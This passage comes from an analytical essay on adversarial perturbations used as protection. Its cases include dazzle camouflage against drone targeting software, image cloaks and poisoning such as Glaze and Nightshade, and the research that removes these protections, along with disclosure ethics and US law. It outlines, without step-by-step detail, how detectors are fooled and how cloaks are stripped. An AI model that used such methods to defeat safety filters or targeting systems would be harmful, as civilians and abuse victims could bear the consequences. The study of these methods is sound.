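The arrangement of the patches therefore mattered as well as their colours. The effect also carried over to other versions of YOLO, where the score fell by an average of 0.37, although one version lost only 0.18. But when the researchers recoloured a finished pattern with another palette, most of the effect disappeared. An army therefore couldn't turn a forest uniform into a desert one just by changing the dyes, and fading or mud might weaken the pattern as well. The researchers didn't print the patterns on cloth or test how easily people could spot them. Schwegmann (2022),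 in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, proposes measuring how well a pattern works against both software and people, and looking for the best compromise.

### Retraining, other sensors and human operators

An enemy that knows about a camouflage pattern can train its detector against it. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a simulated radar test by placing corner reflectors on military vehicles. These are metal shapes that send a radar signal straight back and appear as bright spots. The reflectors lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its precision back to 56%.

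Humphreys told RFE/RL that a drone's classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and start again. The result depends on who is faster. If Russia repaints its trucks every $P$ days and Ukraine needs $R$ days to adapt, the paint works for at most a share

$$\min(R/P,\;1)$$

of the time. With new paint every 60 days and 20 days to retrain, that is a third. Moore made the same point about the tyres in The War Zone. If retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the work has gained very little. Moore wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures and retrain models themselves.

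Ukraine may be able to prepare for new patterns in advance by training its models on artificial images of trucks in thousands of random designs, though Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard endless variation would be to overcome. A drone could also learn to look for the stripes themselves, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Noticing that a model has started to miss things is usually harder than correcting it, because a missed truck triggers no alert, but in this case Russian bloggers helped by posting pictures of the trucks.

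Paint is even less useful against thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana that dazzle paint offers very little protection against them because it doesn't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute added that the paint's effectiveness depends on how a drone combines its sensors and whether the paint hides heat. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* warns that a design that works visually may still stand out in thermal or radar images, though Saab sells camouflage meant to solve this problem.

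Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, helps only if it is done well. A majority vote fails if most of the sensors are wrong at the same time. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movements. They recommend that a military system keep a continuous record of every object and match new detections to it, whatever label each sensor gives.

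A human operator recognises a truck painted with stripes at once. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises strikes, and the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that people still fly the drones remotely. But an operator who supervises several drones may look only at what the software flags. Paint could then hide a truck that the operator would have recognised on sight, and this becomes more likely as each operator handles more drones.

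### When the user is an army

The case for protective attacks rests largely on their protecting people who have little power and can't refuse the systems used on them. A conscript driving a truck may be one of them, and his interest in surviving is stronger than an artist's interest in protecting her style. But his truck may be carrying shells to an invading army. Whether it is good that he gets through depends on what the war is about, and no similar question arises when an artist cloaks a painting.

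Retraining a drone to recognise striped trucks is equally hard to judge in isolation. The retrained drone will probably destroy more trucks and kill more drivers. It could also spare civilians, who share the roads with military traffic in occupied Ukraine, if the software gets better at telling civilian and military vehicles apart. But retraining could instead put civilians at greater risk. Marijan warned that a system trained too hard on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. De Cubber gave RFE/RL the example of software trained to recognise military buses, which should not also flag school buses.

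Suppose a drone unit films 1,000 vehicles in a day, of which 100 are military, and its software flags 40 military vehicles and 9 civilian ones as targets. Engineers then build a more robust model. At a strict threshold, it still flags 40 military vehicles but only 3 civilian ones. At a looser threshold, it flags 90 military vehicles and 27 civilian ones, so the operators have to catch three times as many mistakes as before. A commander chooses the threshold, and so decides whether to use the improved model to reduce errors or to carry out more strikes.

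The law of war applies the same rules on disguise to both sides, regardless of which deserves to win. Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that both Russia and Ukraine have joined, permits ruses, including camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that one has legal protection, for example by pretending to be a civilian, with the intent to betray that belief. Striped trucks and tyres on wings are ruses because neither suggests that the target is legally protected. A red cross on an ammunition truck would be unlawful even if nobody attacked from it, because the treaty separately bans misuse of the emblem.

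A computed pattern could make software label a troop carrier as a school bus while people still saw a troop carrier, a case the drafters of Article 37 can't have had in mind. If the operator relies on the label, and the army designed the pattern to produce it, this seems little different from painting the vehicle yellow, although one could argue that the pattern deceives only a machine and invites nobody's trust. It would still count as perfidy under the article only if the troops used the disguise to kill, injure or capture someone, and not if they just drove past unharmed.

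Camouflage that makes targeting software mistake a military vehicle for a school bus would endanger civilians. Once operators learned that the label "school bus" sometimes meant soldiers, they would have less reason to hold fire when the software detected a real school bus. A pattern that keeps the software from detecting anything doesn't create this risk. Stripes may even reduce it, because they help a human operator tell a military truck from a civilian one.

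## Whether research that defeats these protections is dual-use

Researchers who publish a way to remove the cloaking from paintings can't choose who uses it, because the people who build cloaks and the people who copy art can both read the paper. This differs from retraining a drone to recognise striped trucks, where the engineers know which army will fly it.

Dual-use research has results that people can use to protect or to harm. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the term traditionally separated civilian from military applications, but that civilian criminals can now misuse the same technology. A program that removes cloaks fits the definition. A laboratory can use it to test whether a cloak works, and someone copying pictures can use it to train a model on the uncloaked versions. But most work in computer security also fits, so the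 label alone doesn't settle whether a team should have published. That depends largely on what the paper let people do that they couldn't do before.

### Three kinds of dual-use research

Papers that break a named tool attract the most criticism. Examples include the LightShed paper and Hönig and colleagues' study of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. These researchers know which tool they are weakening, so they can at least write to its makers.

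General robustness methods can also defeat these protections unintentionally. DiffPure, which began as a defence for image classifiers, came out in 2022, a year before Glaze, so its developers could not have warned Glaze's makers. Upscalers and image editors are even less likely to have been built to harm artists, since their developers were not working on security at all. A rule against publishing ways to remove cloaks would miss all this work unless it also covered much ordinary research on image models.

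Papers that publish new protective attacks carry the opposite risk, because someone may use the attack against a system people depend on. A carmaker could use Nightshade's method to promote its own brand, and a burglar could wear the same kind of patterned shirt as a protester. MIRAGE makes commercial AI editors refuse a photo by making it look like forbidden material to their filters. The same method might help a propagandist stop chatbots from examining a doctored news picture.

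Researchers seem more alert to the misuse of attacks than to the misuse of defences. Of the 88 impact statements that Albert and colleagues read, 23 raised security concerns, most often that someone might use a published attack to do harm. Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on the security of language software and found that claims that research was risk-free came more often from papers about defences. Some of those papers described misuse as unlikely or impossible. DiffPure is a good reason to doubt such claims.

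### Whom the breaking teams told

Coordinated disclosure means telling the makers of a flawed system about the flaw before publishing it. Lent and colleagues recommend giving 60 to 90 days' notice and reporting the disclosure in the paper. None of the 80 papers they reviewed reported any coordinated disclosure. The teams that broke image protections mostly did better at this.

| Team | Whom they told | When | What they released |
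|---|---|---|---|
| Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (face cloaks, 2021) | The main text mentions no notice to the makers of Fawkes or LowKey | Not applicable | Public code |
| Hönig and colleagues (style cloaks, 2024) | The makers of the affected tools | Before publication | Public code, with test images for researchers on request |
| Foerster and colleagues (LightShed, 2025) | The makers of the tools | At an unstated date | Code for researchers on request |
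| *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* (2026) | The makers of all six schemes tested, including Mist and UnGANable | Before submitting the paper | Public code and data |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues may have contacted the toolmakers without mentioning it. By their own argument, notice could not have protected photos that companies already held, but it could have led the Fawkes team to warn its users, who had downloaded the tool 500,000 times by April 2021. The public code repository, *FaceCure*, calls ways to overcome cloaks "defenses", in quotation marks. The paper follows its field's convention of calling the person who uses a cloak the attacker and the company the defender, but notes that the company is the one trying to breach someone's privacy.

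Researchers have notified the Glaze team of their attacks at least twice. According to the Glaze home page, the group behind IMPRESS, a 2023 purifier and the first designed specifically to defeat style cloaks, sent the team its paper and code. Hönig and colleagues did the same in 2024.

Researchers have a harder time notifying developers when a method is not aimed at any particular tool. The off-the-shelf team wrote to the makers of the six schemes it had tested, which did not include Glaze. But it counted more than 30 papers since 2024, in leading journals and conferences alone, that protect images with perturbations, and its method may well work on many of those protections. When a whole field shares a weakness, publication may be the only practical way to reach everyone.

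The LightShed team released the least. Researchers have to request access by sending a form to Hanna Foerster, and the project page says that access is for research only. The off-the-shelf team obtained a trained copy, but one of its members, Murtuza Jadliwala, had also co-written the LightShed paper, so this is weak evidence that a researcher with no connection to the team could get one.

Conference rules also affect what teams release. USENIX, which runs the security conference where LightShed appeared, began requiring researchers in 2025 to make their results public or explain why they can't (USENIX, 2024). For 2026, the conference also requires a separate page analysing how the work affects everyone with a stake in it, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025).

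### Why a patch doesn't protect copied images

Coordinated disclosure was developed for software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, tells the company, which writes a fix and sends it to users. By the time the researcher publishes the details, many of the vulnerable copies have been updated. Lent and colleagues describe a case in which Carlini and others reported a weakness to OpenAI and published only after the company had dealt with it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user with one repair.

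Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote the paper on Glaze, and there the same procedure achieved much less. The Glaze team responded quickly, announcing in its note on the attack that version 2.1 would be ready for download later that day. But if a copier had already saved 150 of an artist's 200 cloaked works, the update could help only the other 50 and her future work, and the copier already had far more pictures than fine-tuning needs.

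Lent and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI models, which may need expensive retraining to fix a flaw, where ordinary software would need a few new lines of code. The owner of a flawed model can still retrain it, but someone who cloaks a picture can't fix a copy already saved by the person the cloak was meant to stop.

Waiting to disclose a weakness can also harm artists in a way that it usually doesn't harm software users. If nobody else knows about a browser flaw, users lose little by not knowing about it for 90 days. But a copier can save cloaked pictures now and clean them once a method appears. If 10,000 artists each posted two cloaked works a week, then during a 90-day wait, or about 13 weeks, they would post about 260,000 works with a protection that the researchers already knew was weak.

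Researchers can reduce this harm by warning users before they publish the method. The LightShed researchers came close to doing so. The University of Cambridge announced the weaknesses in June 2025 and described the method only in outline, with the paper due at a conference in August. Artists who saw the news could post less work during the roughly two months before the conference. A toolmaker could also put a short notice on its download page as soon as it confirms that its protection has been broken.

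Lent and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Disclosing the flaw would respect patients' right to know, but it would also worry them about a problem they may be unable to do anything about. Nobody can repair the protection on art that has already been posted either, but artists can use the warning to decide whether to post new work. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for artists than for patients.

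### What each paper added to a copier's abilities

Publication does harm only to the extent that it changes what copiers do. Suppose 1,000 people want to imitate cloaked art and 100 of them would find a working method without help. If 250 succeed after a paper comes out, 150 of those successes are due to the paper. Nobody has measured these numbers for any of the four papers, but the papers' contents give some idea of their size.

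Radiya-Dixit and colleagues probably added very little to what face recognition companies could already do. A company can wait for a better face recogniser without knowing anything about cloaks. Training on cloaked photos is an obvious step for a company with engineers, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that it could happen by accident. Many people have both cloaked and ordinary photos online, perhaps because a friend posted the ordinary ones, and a model trained on both would tend to learn that they show the same person.

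Hönig and colleagues added more to what copiers could do, although their best methods used only existing techniques. Earlier studies, including some by the toolmakers, had reported that much the same techniques failed, and a copier who read them might have given up. The new paper showed that a small variation worked, and knowing which familiar technique works can be as useful as a new one. Hönig and colleagues also concentrated on methods that need no technical expertise, which they considered the greater risk to artists. This made the paper good evidence that Glaze was weak, but also more useful to an unskilled copier. Still, the paper added only a limited amount, because Glaze had already done poorly against an ordinary fine-tuning script with no removal step.

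LightShed probably helped companies that collect pictures in bulk the most, because it recognises almost all Nightshade pictures, while general filters had let most of them through. Restricting the code does little to stop such companies, since their engineers could probably rebuild the program from the published description. The restriction is a bigger obstacle for hobbyists, but they have only a few pictures to clean and easier ways to clean them.

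The off-the-shelf paper mainly publicized something anyone can do by typing a short request into an image editor. A copier might well try it without reading any research, and the commercial editing for all the experiments cost the team about $73. Withholding the code would have achieved almost nothing, because the paper's summary explains the idea.

### Publishing the finding and publishing the code

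Phillip Rieger, one of the LightShed researchers, gave the usual defence of publication in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*. Rieger said the team was "playing nice" by informing people, whereas "the bad guys" would not. A company that had learned to remove the cloaking from pictures would indeed have no reason to announce it.

The one suspected case of secret removal involves Microsoft's Azure face recognition, which the University of Chicago described as being in a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with the Fawkes developers. Microsoft apparently changed Azure several months before Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published their paper, so if the company meant to defeat Fawkes, it didn't need critics' help. This supports the argument about secret removal only for companies with skilled engineers, and doesn't show that a hobbyist copying one illustrator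 would have found a method alone.

Users also have a right to know when a tool they rely on is weak. This is a strong reason to publish how often a cloak fails and for which kinds of art, but most artists have no use for the attack code. Without the code, though, the claim might not have been convincing. The Glaze team's own version of Noisy Upscaling made the attack look weaker than it was until Hönig and colleagues privately shared their code, which was enough to resolve the question.

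The better argument for public code is that it helps people who build the next protection. Lent and colleagues note that criminals will find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while busy defenders may not. Because the Noisy Upscaling method was public, Park and colleagues could test their new protection against it in 2026, and they learned that the protection fails. Without that test, they might have told artists that it withstood attempts to remove it. But only a few dozen groups build such tools, so sharing code on request could serve most of them, if the people holding it answer promptly and don't favour their friends.

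Publishing these attacks also harms people whose work is already out of their control. An artist who posted 200 cloaked pictures before June 2024 did not agree to have anyone test her protection in public. Glaze's makers say home users do much of the copying, and a ready-made removal program helps them most. This harm is a weak reason to suppress a finding, since the artist would keep posting without knowing that her protection can be removed, but it is a better reason not to make removal convenient. Turning the research code into a one-click program for copiers would add to the harm without telling artists or toolmakers anything new.

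### Glaze's closed code

The Glaze team also withholds the source code of its free program, "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", according to the home page. A copier who could read the code would know which models the cloak targets and how the program chooses a style, and might use this to design a better tool for removing the cloak.

A copier can learn a lot from Glaze without seeing its code. The team designed it to run offline so that artists don't have to send in their art. This protects their privacy, but it also means that a copier could run the program on thousands of pictures without the team noticing. That would produce pairs of treated and untreated pictures of the kind LightShed learns from. This is harder with WebGlaze, the browser version, because it is open only to invited artists who don't use generative AI, but anyone can use the downloadable program.

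A rough comparison suggests that keeping a tool's code secret has not helped much so far. Hönig and colleagues had the code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth but not for Glaze, yet Noisy Upscaling worked only slightly less well against Glaze than against the other two, and that gap could have other causes. Noisy Upscaling doesn't use a tool's code, so the comparison can't show how much secrecy would help against someone who wanted to exploit the code.

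Secrecy hinders independent testers and, through them, harms artists. Hönig and colleagues had to use the Windows program without seeing its code, because the Glaze team was unable to share it. Outsiders can still test new versions by running them, but they can't see what version 2.1 changed or predict where it will fail. A reasonable compromise would be to give the code to a few outside testers who agree not to pass it on, much as the LightShed team does with its own program. The Glaze team has already done something similar on a small scale by sending Hönig and colleagues its fine-tuning script, which helped them work out why their results differed from the original study's.

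### Artists who stay out of the tests

Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part, so the people with the most at stake had little influence on the study.

Lent and colleagues describe a similar conflict in security research on languages with few speakers. Testing without a community's consent treats its language as material for experiments, but waiting for consent may leave its speakers exposed to criminals, who won't wait. Hönig and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by showing living artists' work only with their permission and keeping the others anonymous. But the paper's main text doesn't mention asking artists for permission to train models on their work, and training without permission is what Glaze users object to. A model trained for a test and then deleted does far less damage than one that an imitator puts online, but an artist might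 still expect researchers to ask permission.

More artists might take part if they had some control over the results. A team could recruit them with the toolmaker's help, agree in advance to delete the models, and tell each artist privately how well the cloak had protected her work before publishing averages. Artists can't easily find this out for themselves, so the test would be useful to them.

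### Who pays for the research

Military funding is common in the wider field. Albert and colleagues examined 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 2020 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 32 had military funding, 60 had funding from other government bodies and 28 had industry funding, with many papers drawing on several sources. Only nine had money from non-profit organisations or other funders, not counting academic fellowships. Only five of the 88 impact statements considered the ethics of doing the research.

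These figures don't show who pays for work on removing cloaks. Albert and colleagues also warn that it is too simple to say military funding leads directly to offensive technology, though they think it can influence researchers' priorities. Military funding is most likely to affect artists indirectly. A defence ministry that wants target recognition to withstand camouflage has good reason to fund general robustness methods, and anyone can try those methods on a cloaked painting once they are public.

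The papers that broke image protections have clearer links to the AI industry. The US National Science Foundation and a Google research award supported the off-the-shelf study. Carlini co-wrote the papers on face cloaks and on Glaze while working at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google makes image generators, so it might benefit if artists lost faith in cloaks. But the Glaze team reproduced the attack's effect on version 1.1 of its own tool, so readers don't have to rely on Google for the results. A company that wanted to use cloaked art would also have had more to gain by keeping the method secret.

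### Whether anyone has misused the papers

There is no publicly known case of a copier using any of these papers against an artist, or of a face recognition company using one against a person with cloaked photos. Microsoft's apparent change to Azure came too early to count as one. In ordinary software, misuse can follow disclosure quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

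The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because a good imitation of an artist's style doesn't show whether the copier removed the cloaking from pictures or had no need to. After a network intrusion, by contrast, investigators can often work out which flaw the intruder used.

Researchers could instead look for an overall effect, using websites where hobbyists share models that imitate particular artists. They could count new models for 200 artists who had cloaked their work and 200 similar artists who had not, in the year before the attack on Glaze became public in June 2024 and in the year after. Suppose the count rose from 60 to 90 for artists without cloaks and from 40 to 80 for artists with them. If the second count had grown at the same rate as the first, it would have reached only 60. The paper would be one possible explanation for the other 20 or so models.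 To make a stronger case, the researchers would have to check whether the uploaders mentioned removing the cloaks first.

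## How safety researchers can weigh a protective attack

Besides asking whom a paper would help, a researcher has to judge whether a given attack deserves help or opposition. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, call adversarial attacks neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent. They encourage socially useful attacks on condition of "not introducing new kinds of societal harm". Intent is a poor guide, because poisoning a model does the same damage to its users whatever the attacker's reasons. The condition about harm is better but too loose, since it would allow an attack that causes only familiar kinds of harm.

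### The questions that decide a case

The most important question is what the targeted system does and to whom. The same face recogniser can be used for good or bad purposes, so a researcher has to judge the use that the attack would disrupt.

It also matters whether the person using the attack could have refused to let their work be used for training. The Nightshade paper suggests that Disney might poison its own pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other companies on poisoning the concept "mermaid". Disney has lawyers and can negotiate licences, so lack of consent is a much weaker argument for Disney than for an illustrator, although both would use the same program.

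Researchers can next consider who bears the errors and whether the attack affects only the user's own data. A cloak usually passes this test, but one that imitates a real person's face could fail it, as in Janssen and Carton's example of police flagging an innocent person. Designers can avoid this by not aiming the cloak at another person's face, as LowKey's designers did.

The protection's benefit and how long it lasts depend on whether it works against an adaptive attacker. The researcher should then compare it with the alternatives and count only the additional benefit. A computed pattern, for example, adds no protection if an ordinary scarf hides a face from a camera equally well.

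These questions don't carry equal weight. If the system protects children from abuse, no answer to the others can justify defeating it.

### Five cases

| | Cloaked selfie | Cloaked portfolio | Poisoned artwork | Patterned shirt | Perturbation hiding abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do, and to whom? | Identifies people from scraped photos | Imitates an artist | Makes pictures for the public | Logs passers-by | Finds images of abused children |
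| Could the person refuse it? | Rarely | Rarely, if clients need to see the work | Rarely, if scrapers ignore opt-outs | Only by staying away | An abuser has no right to refuse |
| Who bears the errors? | The recognition company | The copier | Anyone who uses the model | The camera's operator, and sometimes the wearer | The children |
| Does the effect stay with the user's own data? | Yes, unless the cloak imitates a real person | Yes | No | Yes | No, the images show someone else |
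| Does it work against an adaptive attacker? | Not for long | Poorly, though it may stop casual copiers | Unproven on commercial models | Unproven on police cameras | Even a brief success does harm |
| What are the alternatives? | Posting less, limits on face databases | Blocking crawlers, licensing | Cloaking, opt-outs, licensing | Covering the face, limits on cameras | None needed |
| Verdict | Acceptable with a clear warning | Acceptable with a clear warning | Doubtful unless narrowly aimed | Acceptable, but nobody should rely on it | Never acceptable |

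Whether poisoning artwork is acceptable depends on which prompts the artist targets. If a thousand illustrators poison "dragon", a child who asks for a dragon gets a bad picture. Karla Ortiz wished that typing her name would produce bananas, which would instead affect people trying to imitate her. Targeting a name might also take fewer poisoned pictures. If a training collection held 500 pictures linked to an artist's name, the 2% rule from Nightshade's small model would require about 10 poisoned ones. The effect could still spread to similar artists, as it did when poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for Michael Whelan.

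A shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from street cameras may also hide them from the camera of a car with automatic braking, a risk that makers of these shirts rarely discuss. Many cars have other sensors that might still detect the wearer, but nobody seems to have tested the shirts against such cars. A designer should do so before selling a shirt.

A photographer who hides protesters' faces from face recognition uses the same method an abuser would use to get pictures past an abuse filter. But face recognition puts the protesters at risk, while the filter protects the people in the pictures.

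### Where the main views disagree

The Chicago team would accept the cloaked portfolio, while Hönig and colleagues would warn the artist against relying on it. They disagree mainly about whether artists post more because they trust a cloak, which a survey could settle.

The disagreement over poisoned artwork is harder to settle with evidence. The Chicago team holds companies responsible for what they scrape, while people who want robust models object that poisoning harms users who took nothing from anyone. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), a defence of poisoning by academics at Monash University, concedes that people trust AI too much and may believe a poisoned model's mistakes. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on the public's bargaining power over technology companies, points out that if a company detects and deletes the poison, poisoning turns into a data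 strike, in which people withhold their data. Therefore, the better companies filter their data, the less poisoning harms users.

Albert and colleagues would defend the patterned shirt when a protester wears it. Someone who wants every detector to be robust would rather fix the detector and restrict the police by law. That person also has a simple reason to condemn the perturbed abuse images, which is that nobody should be able to fool any system. Albert and colleagues have to distinguish the two cases by what each system is for. This takes more judgment, but it doesn't require helping the police before the law restricts them. The critics who warn of false security mostly don't object to the shirt, because its wearer can respond to the camera.

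### Whether removing a cloak breaks US copyright law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998, protects technical locks on copyrighted works. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), from a lawsuit by record companies against the music generator Suno, explains that the section treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control, such as the encryption on a DVD, keeps people from opening a work without permission. The section prohibits both bypassing an access control and supplying tools to bypass it. A copy control limits what people can do with a work they can already open, and the section prohibits only supplying tools to bypass it.

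A cloak is probably not an access control. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, an access control must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access. A visitor can see a cloaked painting, and a scraper can save it, without any of these. Saylor repeated an earlier court's analogy, in which a lock on a house's back door doesn't control access if the front door has no lock.

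The Chicago team took the opposite view in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They argued that applying Glaze "likely qualifies" as both an opt-out and an access control, but called the use of Section 1201 against removal an open question. A July 2026 ruling gives them some support. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge accepted that Google's system for blocking bots could be an access control even though people could read the same pages. The judge compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for other visitors. A cloak also treats people and machines differently, but the bot blocker keeps the page from the scraper, while a cloaked picture reaches the scraper in full and only affects what a model learns from it.

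A cloak might instead be a copy control, which has to limit "the exercise of a right of a copyright owner". This is doubtful too, because copyright doesn't cover style and a cloaked file is as easy to copy as any other. Even if a court accepted the argument, someone who removed a cloak at home would not violate Section 1201. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) explains that Congress didn't ban the act of circumventing a copy control because it reasoned that ordinary copyright law already prohibits infringement. People who distribute removal tools would be at more risk, because Section 1201 does ban tools that are designed primarily for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for circumvention. LightShed, which exists to detect and remove protections, comes closer to this description than an ordinary upscaler.

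If artists won the argument that a cloak is an access control, they would gain a claim against copiers, but they might regret it because they might lose the independent researchers who tell them when a cloak has failed. Removing a cloak without permission would be unlawful even for a use that copyright permits, and that could include removing it to test whether it works. The statute exempts encryption research and security testing, but neither exemption fits a cloaked painting well, because the first concerns scrambled works and the second concerns computers whose owners have agreed to the test. Regulators can grant temporary exemptions, but *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that these cover individual acts of circumvention and not the distribution of tools.

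Section 1201 offers even less help to someone who cloaks a selfie, because it exempts lawfully authorised investigations by US police and intelligence agencies. It also doesn't require a computing product to respond to any particular protection, so a company could probably sell an image generator that cloaks happen not to affect.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a cloak falls under either part of the statute. The nearest cases are about scraping. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) counted more than twenty such lawsuits by May. On 18 August, Judge Saylor let the record companies add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloads. He and the judge in the Reddit case both assumed for the time being that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so neither ruling settles how those protections actually work.

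### Whether poisoning can count as unlawful damage

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits damaging a computer without authorisation as well as breaking into one. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) applied the act to an experiment in which researchers poisoned medical data and changed the doses that a model recommended. They thought such an attack could "plausibly" break the law, because prosecutors could describe the poisoned examples as code that damaged the model. They were less sure about systems that learn from whatever the public gives them, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it is hard to say when harmless inputs become malicious or when such a model counts as damaged.

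An artist who posts poisoned drawings on her own website can also argue in her defence that she sent the company nothing and that its crawler took the pictures. A prosecutor would have to show that she still caused the transmission and intended the damage. Intent would be easier to prove against Poison Fountain's organisers, who say they want to damage AI systems, than against an artist who wants companies to leave her pictures alone. Someone who feeds poisoned data directly into a company's service would have a weaker defence than either.

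The Monash academics say the legal position of individuals is unclear. They write that US or UK computer-misuse laws may apply and that interfering with a model would probably breach the company's terms of service. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to guard against poisoning. No court appears to have ruled on an artist's use of poisoning.

### Licence-plate laws

The law is clearest on licence plates, where some legislators have written rules that cover reading by machines as well as by people. The musician and engineer Benn Jordan demonstrated a decal of small dots that leaves a plate readable to the eye but often stops plate readers from recognising it as a plate. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) reported that Florida's new law appears to cover the decal.

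The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, prohibits attaching material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the ability to record any detail. Doing so knowingly is a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail. Buying or possessing an "obscuring device" carries the same penalty, and making or selling one is a more serious offence. It is less certain that a sticker counts as a "device", so someone who owns one but never puts it on a car may have a defence.

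A patterned car wrap is a harder case because it could stop a camera from detecting the car, and so from recording the plate, without covering the plate. A prosecutor could argue that a wrap surrounding the plate is material "around" it, but no court seems to have decided this.

*Check your license plates* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a narrower law in Kansas, in force since 1 July 2026, that requires plates to be clearly visible and legible from a reasonably safe distance. Jordan's dots might satisfy that, since people can still read the plate. Penalties include fines of up to $2,500 and possible jail time, but police may only give warnings for the first six months.

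### What the alternatives can stop

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs such as robots.txt | Crawlers whose owners respect them | Crawlers that ignore them, and people who save pictures by hand |
| The EU's reservation of rights | Lawful mining of the reserved works by AI companies | Mining for scientific research, and copiers whom nobody can trace |
| Crawler blocking | Much automated downloading | Bots that pass as people, and copies saved earlier |
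| Licensing | Scraping by companies that would rather pay | Hobbyists, and companies that refuse to pay |
| Bans on face databases or plate readers | Use by everyone the ban covers, even with old photos | Secret users and operators elsewhere |

Opt-outs have little legal force in the United States. In December 2025 a judge ruled that robots.txt doesn't control access, because a crawler can ignore it. The judge called its instructions "merely requests" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

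The EU gives an opt-out more weight. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner can make this reservation by machine-readable means, such as a tag in a file. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. A cloak alone would be a poor way to make a reservation because it doesn't specify which rights the artist is reserving. No court appears to have decided whether a cloak could count. An artist in Europe can use a tag to support a legal claim and a cloak to hinder copiers who ignore the tag.

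Crawler blocking makes licensing more likely, because a company that can't easily take the pictures has more reason to pay for them. In the Reddit ruling, according to Loeb & Loeb, the judge similarly found it plausible that the scraping tool had cost Reddit money by removing the AI company Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence. Reddit already has licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI, but most illustrators have far less to sell. They would need a portfolio site or a collecting society to negotiate for them, and a say in how it shared the money.

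Bans are the only measure in the table that can protect people whose clear photos are already online. Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, whether or not the photos are clear.

Public opinion is also turning against plate readers. In early September 2026, Florida, whose law punishes people for hiding plates from cameras, banned local police from placing plate readers on state highways. KSL's *Florida bans highway license-plate readers as backlash over surveillance spreads* reports that Texas had just paused state funding for Flock's cameras, and that 47% of Americans opposed having them in their community while 38% were in favour. In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a plan for state laws to end mass surveillance with plate readers (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026, *EFF’s State Legislative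 Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*). State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* cites a count of at least 28 states with statutes on plate readers, though a statute may only limit how long police keep the data.

### Building, testing, breaking and declining

Building a protective perturbation makes most sense when the person misusing the picture bears the consequences of its errors and no simpler measure would work. Engineers who build one should plan for its failure by recording which version was used on each picture, so that users can find out which of their pictures a new attack affects.

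Testing these tools is nearly always worthwhile because people already rely on them. Trying to break one is a stricter test, and it is most worthwhile when the tool has many users and no independent team has tried. If a tool has few users and its makers already say that it fails, another break would teach people little. A researcher who finds a weakness still has to decide how much to publish, and when.

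Researchers who test live commercial systems also take a legal risk. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a service in a way its terms forbid could be an offence under some readings of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases of "good-faith security research", according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by running an open model on their own computers, though they learn less about the systems people encounter.

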